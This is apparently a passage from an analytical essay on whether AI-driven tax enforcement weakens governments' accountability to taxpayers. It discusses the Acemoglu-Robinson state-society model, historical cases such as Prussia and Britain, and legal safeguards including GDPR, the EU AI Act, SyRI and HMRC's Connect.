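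Their account of why surveillance tends to grow is more persuasive. Courts and legislatures take years to respond to each new tool, their rules mostly cover future collection rather than data already held, and information spreads from the agency that gathered it to others. The US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk by 2006. The public learned of it in 2013, Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, and the narrower scheme that replaced it still gathered more than 434 million records in 2018. Lawmakers can easily loosen a rule that protects privacy too much, but nobody can recall data that several agencies have copied, and that would include a tax office's files on every household's spending.

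Citizens can adopt privacy technology without waiting for the law. Encrypted messages and virtual private networks, which conceal what a person does online, help people to organise. Shielded payments matter most for tax. They conceal who paid whom and how much, so they can hide digital income roughly as cash can hide a builder's.

Governments have resisted these payments harder than the other tools. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match withdrawals with deposits. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Five months later American prosecutors won a conviction against a co-founder, Roman Storm, on one charge. A Dutch court had already sentenced another co-founder to more than five years in prison, and he appealed.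 Shielded payments may therefore protect a determined minority, but few customers are likely to pay for a new bathroom this way, and the bathroom itself would remain as evidence of the work.

Other cryptographic methods let someone prove a single fact, such as that their income is below a limit, without revealing anything else. A tax office could then check what it needs and see little more. Alston and Carugati suspect that less intrusive checks could also weaken public resistance and lead governments to check more things.

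### When only the state's side gains

Whether taxpayers keep up with the state may matter more than how much stronger either side gets. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models politics as a contest between an elite that runs the state and the rest of society. The state's capacity consists of things like officials, records and tax systems, and society's capacity is its ability to organise. The two sides fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The side with more capacity usually wins, but luck plays a part.

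Extra capacity is worth most when the two sides are nearly equal, because a little more could change the result. When the gap is large, the stronger side doesn't need more and the weaker side gives up. Capacity decays without upkeep and is harder to build from a low level. For example, the first national tax register or trade union is the hardest to create.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Let the benefit of more capacity be 1 minus the gap between the sides. The cost starts at 0.3 and rises with the amount a side builds. A side below 0.4 pays an extra cost equal to its shortfall, and every side loses 0.1 per period to decay. Each side builds until cost equals benefit, so its capacity changes in each period by:

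0.6 − gap − shortfall

It can never fall by more than 0.1, the rate of decay. In the next example, the state gets a sudden boost of 0.4 in three different countries.

| Society's capacity at the start | State's capacity at the start | Outcome without the boost | Outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | State disappears | Both reach 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both reach 1 | Both reach 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Both reach 1 | Society falls to 0, state settles at 0.6 |

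The same improvement helps the country with a weak state, makes no lasting difference where society is strong, and does lasting harm where society is weaker. In that last country, the boost raises the state's strength to 0.9. The gap of 0.6 between state and society and society's shortfall of 0.1 add up to 0.7, which is more than 0.6, so society stops investing. Without competition from society, the state also invests less and ends up weaker than it would have been without the boost. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that states are strongest in the long run when society can compete with them.

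Their historical examples are Switzerland, Montenegro and Prussia, where the pressure of war had different effects. It drove the self-governing Swiss cantons to build a common state that their assemblies could control. Montenegro's clans remained strong enough to resist a state and revolted when their prince tried to raise taxes in 1853.

Prussia best fits the collection argument. In 1653 its ruler, Frederick William, persuaded the Estates of Brandenburg to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years and let him collect the money himself. In exchange, he exempted the nobles from tax. He used tax collection to build a bureaucracy, then taxed without the Estates' agreement and arrested or intimidated their leaders. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters. Boucoyannis would point to the exemption, which gave the nobles, the people best able to resist him, less reason to do so.

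Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that the Swiss collected about 10 per cent of national income in tax in 1860 and the Prussians 5 per cent, as their theory predicts. The Swiss figure is uncertain because they found no records of the cantons' total taxes and inferred the totals from much later ones. The theory also depends on impatience, because if the state and society both care enough about the distant future, the model has only one lasting outcome, in which both become strong.

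Nobody has measured how large a boost AI gives a state. The boost from tax enforcement alone is probably much smaller than 0.4 in rich countries, where audits bring in about 3 per cent of tax revenue. In the model, society's capacity is its power to organise, which catching tax cheats does not directly reduce. Police surveillance could reduce it directly, so surveillance is the more dangerous use of AI in the model.

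### Democracies, weak democracies and autocracies

These differences in starting position suggest that the collection argument fails at different steps in different countries. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four language models rate the power of the state and of society in twelve countries, decade by decade, from 0 to 10. The models rated state and society as strong and roughly balanced in Britain, France, the United States and India. They rated the state as dominant in China and Iran, and weak in Congo, Lebanon and Somalia. One model put Zambia in between, at 5.8 for society and 6.0 for the state. The ratings are a rough guide, because the models had probably learned from the same expert opinions that Songhori used to check them. Their estimates of how state power changed over time hardly matched the experts'.

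In established democracies, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that accountability would decline. Withholding tax from wages removed most of the need for wage earners' cooperation generations ago, and voters can still dismiss their governments. AI mainly adds power over the self-employed, who also vote. People who cannot vote are more exposed. The IRS, for example, has given immigrants' addresses to immigration authorities.

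In weak democracies, where elections are real but courts and parties are fragile, replacement is the weakest part of the argument for now. Tablets raised revenue in Ghana by leading collectors to people willing to pay, and most property owners in Freetown could ignore a bill from a fully computerised register. But electronic invoices and bank payments could change that within a few years, and these countries would have fewer other protections if they did. These countries are also the most likely to resemble the third country in the table, so the collection argument should be taken most seriously there. A better tax office could equally give them a state worth controlling, as in the first country.

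In autocracies, the weakest link in the argument is taxpayers' leverage. Rulers have needed their subjects' taxes for thousands of years without becoming accountable to them. Cooperation there usually wins taxpayers concessions, such as the Chinese government's decision to leave most homeowners untaxed, and AI may let rulers withdraw some of these. Some restraints would remain. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces and have to fear an uprising. A ruler who used better records to start taxing homes would also send millions of people a new bill, and the experiments in Congo and Uganda suggest that people who receive a tax bill expect more from their government.

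## Laws that could keep tax collection answerable

If a tax office can collect without taxpayers' help, refusing to pay puts little pressure on a government. A parliament can still apply pressure by withholding its consent, as long as ministers need its vote to collect a tax or spend the money. Other laws limit what a tax office may find out and what it may automate. Some governments also tell people each year what they have paid in tax. Most of these measures already exist in some form, but tax offices are exempt from several of them.

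### Taxes that lapse

Britain introduced income tax in 1799 to pay for war with France, and it is still legally temporary. It expires every 5 April unless Parliament renews it, although the House of Commons can vote to let the government keep collecting it for a few months while the full law passes. Corporation tax also needs a yearly vote. The two taxes supply about a third of the government's revenue. In the invented example of a nationwide tax strike, withholding and strong enforcement left only 8 per cent of revenue at risk, so Parliament can hold back far more than taxpayers can.

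The vote matters even when collection is automatic, because whoever deducts the tax needs legal authority to do it. In 1912 Thomas Gibson Bowles, a former member of Parliament, sued the Bank of England for deducting income tax from his dividends before that year's tax law had passed. The Commons had approved the tax in a resolution, as was customary, but the judge ruled that this was not enough. Bowles won even though he had no chance to refuse payment. Parliament then changed the law to give such resolutions temporary legal force.

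In 1909 the House of Lords rejected the government's budget, which included the annual renewal of income tax. The government lost its authority to collect the tax, had to borrow, and called an election. The power to block renewal is strong, but it need not belong to voters, since most of the Lords had inherited their seats. Parliament ended their veto over tax laws in 1911. In ordinary years renewal is a formality, because the government usually controls the Commons. The requirement would matter most if ministers tried to govern without Parliament.

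When taxes do not lapse, a government can keep collecting them even if parliament rejects its budget, as happened in Prussia. The 1850 constitution kept existing taxes in force until a new law changed them. In 1862 the parliament refused to approve a budget that paid for the king's army reforms. The new chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, went on collecting the old taxes and spent the money without an approved budget for four years. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the parliament retroactively approved the spending.

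### Control of spending and expiry dates

The American income tax is permanent, but under the Constitution the government can't spend money without a law. When Congress failed to agree on spending in October 2025, parts of the government closed for 43 days while employers kept withholding tax. Congress's control over spending would also cover money from oil or AI companies, which ordinary taxpayers can't cut off by refusing to pay tax. But pensions and interest on the debt don't need a yearly vote, and a president can also decline to spend what Congress has approved. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion of foreign aid.

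Legislatures can also put an expiry date on an enforcement power. Its supporters then need a majority to renew it, instead of its opponents needing one to repeal it, so a deadlocked legislature ends the power by doing nothing. The American law behind the collection of phone records had such a date, which forced Congress to narrow the scheme in 2015. Congress let the narrower version lapse in 2020.

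A French law that took effect in 2020 allowed a three-year trial in which tax officials could collect and analyse what people post publicly on social networks and sales sites. Parliament later extended and widened the trial. An expiry date therefore guarantees a debate, but it doesn't stop parliament from renewing the power, and it doesn't remove records already collected unless the law orders the tax office to delete them.

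### Which records the state may join

Courts in two European countries have stopped governments from using combined records to score people. A Dutch system called SyRI pooled data from many agencies to identify possible tax and benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life. The law behind SyRI did not explain how the system calculated risk, so people could not defend themselves against a bad score.

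Slovakia required shops to use cash registers that sent every sale to the tax office, where software used the data to choose audits. Thirty-three members of parliament challenged this system, eKasa, partly because it could link purchases to individual buyers and so reveal their religion or politics. Owens, Stern and colleagues explain in *AI Governance and Taxpayers’ Rights in a Digital Age* that parliament had made rules for the cash registers but none for the software that scored people. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2021 and asked for transparency, protection for individuals and supervision of the system as a whole.

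Nezhad Nisi and colleagues think these rulings achieved less than they seem to, because either parliament could have revived its system with a clearer law and a check for discrimination. That is true, but having to pass such a law is a form of accountability, because ministers have to describe the system in public and win a vote.

Britain's tax office, HMRC, has run its data-matching system, Connect, under its general powers since 2010. By 2023 Connect held about 55 billion items of data, and it reportedly prompts 90 per cent of HMRC's investigations. No law requires HMRC to test Connect's accuracy.

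A 1988 US law regulates how agencies match government databases. Agencies must sign an agreement that expires after 18 months unless they renew it, and they must independently verify a match before they cut anyone's benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme would not have met that verification requirement. However, the law exempts matches made for tax administration.

### Who makes the decision

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to offer taxpayers more protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A decision still counts as solely automated if an official merely clicks "approve".

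The word "solely" excludes most tax cases. Owens and colleagues point out that a tax decision usually passes through several departments, which makes it hard to show that a machine made it alone. But the officials may not look carefully at each case. Someone who approves 200 flagged returns in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An audit score that officials nearly always follow might qualify on the same reasoning. But governments can still exempt their tax offices. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and Article 23 lets countries restrict many data rights to protect tax collection. Germany's tax code permits automated risk systems and forbids publishing their details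 if that could endanger the uniform application of tax law. The GDPR also doesn't protect companies.

These rules were still under discussion in late 2026. EU governments agreed in October on the changes they want to the GDPR. Their next step was to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law passed in 2024, puts the strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These duties include risk management, data quality and human oversight. Its treatment of tax offices depends on the task:

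| What the office uses AI for | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to audit, and other administrative tax work | No |
| Deciding claims for welfare benefits | Yes |
| Profiling people in criminal investigations | Yes |

The EU's AI Act would class a model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal as high-risk, but not a similar model that the same office used to choose tax audits. The Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so most taxpayers do not have it. The line between administrative and criminal work is also unclear, because an office often learns only after an audit whether a mistake was deliberate. Owens and colleagues warn that this lets authorities choose the more lenient set of rules.

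Amendments in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's strict duties for systems in areas such as welfare and policing until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softened one of the few duties that apply to every organisation using AI, including tax offices. These organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it. However, the law also lets users of lower-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. A tax office could use such data to check whether its audit model singles out a minority.

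Since 2020, British law has allowed a computer to do anything that officers of HMRC, the tax authority, may do, including opening an inquiry into someone's taxes. But before HMRC takes a debt directly from a person's bank account, it must visit them and allow 30 days for objections, and it must leave at least £5,000 in their accounts. The visit may protect taxpayers more than a general right to human review would, because it takes staff time and so limits how quickly HMRC can take money from large numbers of accounts.

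### Rights, explanations and an independent reviewer

Many countries have a taxpayers' charter, a list of what people may expect from the tax office. *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 58 per cent of jurisdictions had a charter or something similar, but fewer than half had a legally binding one. No international treaty deals specifically with taxpayers' rights in relation to AI. Owens and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary code of conduct, because a binding treaty might force countries to rewrite their tax procedures. They also want a clear right to appeal against automated decisions.

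Existing rights can be hard to use. Between 2013 and 2020 the Dutch tax office kept a fraud blacklist of more than 270,000 people and businesses, including nearly 1,800 children. About 5,100 employees could open it, five times the official number. The data protection regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million, but the courts held that the breach did not invalidate anyone's tax bill. Because one part of the state paid this fine to another, it gave taxpayers very little leverage.

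In Australia, the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter about what he owed. An official later said that the letter was not a real decision, and in 2018 the Federal Court agreed with the office. A taxpayer can therefore rely on an automated letter that does not bind the government. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues propose that taxpayers should not have to bear the cost of a chatbot's mistakes.

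Guglyuvatyy's main proposal is an independent AI system that would examine the tax office's decisions. It would check the data and the legal reasoning, explain each decision in terms of statutes and past cases, and look for bias across many decisions. Human officials would still make the final decisions. The system would address a shortage of supervision. Australian auditors found that 74 per cent of the tax office's AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment.

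The proposal depends on explanations that accurately reflect how the first system works. Górski and colleagues tested several explanation methods on a fraud model developed with the Buenos Aires tax authority. According to Nezhad Nisi and colleagues, Górski's team concluded that the methods needed more work before they could be used for tax decisions, but that a combination of them could become good enough. A second AI system trained on similar records might also repeat the first one's errors.

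Keeping the reviewer independent is probably the harder problem, because a finance ministry that supplies its budget and data can also withdraw them. The reviewer would need guaranteed access to the records, a budget that ministers cannot cut, and the right to publish its findings. The United States has a weaker version, a taxpayer advocate who works inside the IRS but reports directly to Congress.

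*An AI-Powered Automated Tax Code Must Uphold Core Principles* (2025), an opinion article by the tax lawyer Sofía Larrea in Bloomberg Government, proposes further safeguards. An independent authority would review important algorithms before a tax office used them, and the public could comment on the rules they contain. The office would keep logs of its decisions for courts to examine, and the law would protect whistleblowers. As a package for tax enforcement, these measures remain a proposal.

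### Showing people what they pay

Rules about taxes are more useful if voters notice those taxes. In 2014, Britain began sending people yearly statements showing how much income tax and National Insurance they had paid and how the government had spent it. Australia introduced a similar receipt that year. But a government that writes the statement also chooses what it shows. Critics in Britain objected that the large "welfare" category included public-sector pensions, which made spending on benefits for the unemployed look bigger than it was.

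In an experiment published in 2018, the political scientist Lucy Barnes and colleagues found that people who saw the British statements learned more about public spending, but their attitudes to taxes and spending barely changed. The statements may still help people judge a minister's claims, an effect the experiment did not set out to measure. In Paler's Indonesian study, disappointing spending figures did make people more willing to complain.

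Statements may also be too weak a remedy for hidden taxes. As with electronic tolls, people no longer hand over the money themselves, and a yearly summary does not make them notice each payment. A notice before each large deduction, with the amount, the law behind it and a way to object, would do more. It would also annoy people, which is partly its purpose but makes it unattractive to governments.

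### Governments that disobey

All these rules work only if someone can force the government to obey them. Bismarck overrode the Prussian parliament's control of spending and stayed in office. The IRS shared immigrants' addresses even though the law forbade it. If the bargaining account is right, a ruler who no longer needs taxpayers' cooperation may have no reason to obey a law meant to replace that need as a check on power.

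Courts, elections and newspapers do not get their power from tax alone. Judges rely on officials and police who are used to obeying rulings, and opposition parties want to win office. Reporters have readers no matter what the tax office knows about them. Pressure of this kind made the Dutch and Australian governments back down.

Politicians who expect to lose power one day also have a selfish reason to restrict the tax office, because their rivals will inherit it. A party that never expects to lose has no such reason, so the rules are easiest to pass where people already have other protections and hardest in the weak democracies where automated enforcement is most dangerous. Timing matters a great deal there, because a legislature can demand expiry dates and an independent reviewer in return for approving a new system, but has much less to bargain with once the system is running and collecting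 money automatically.
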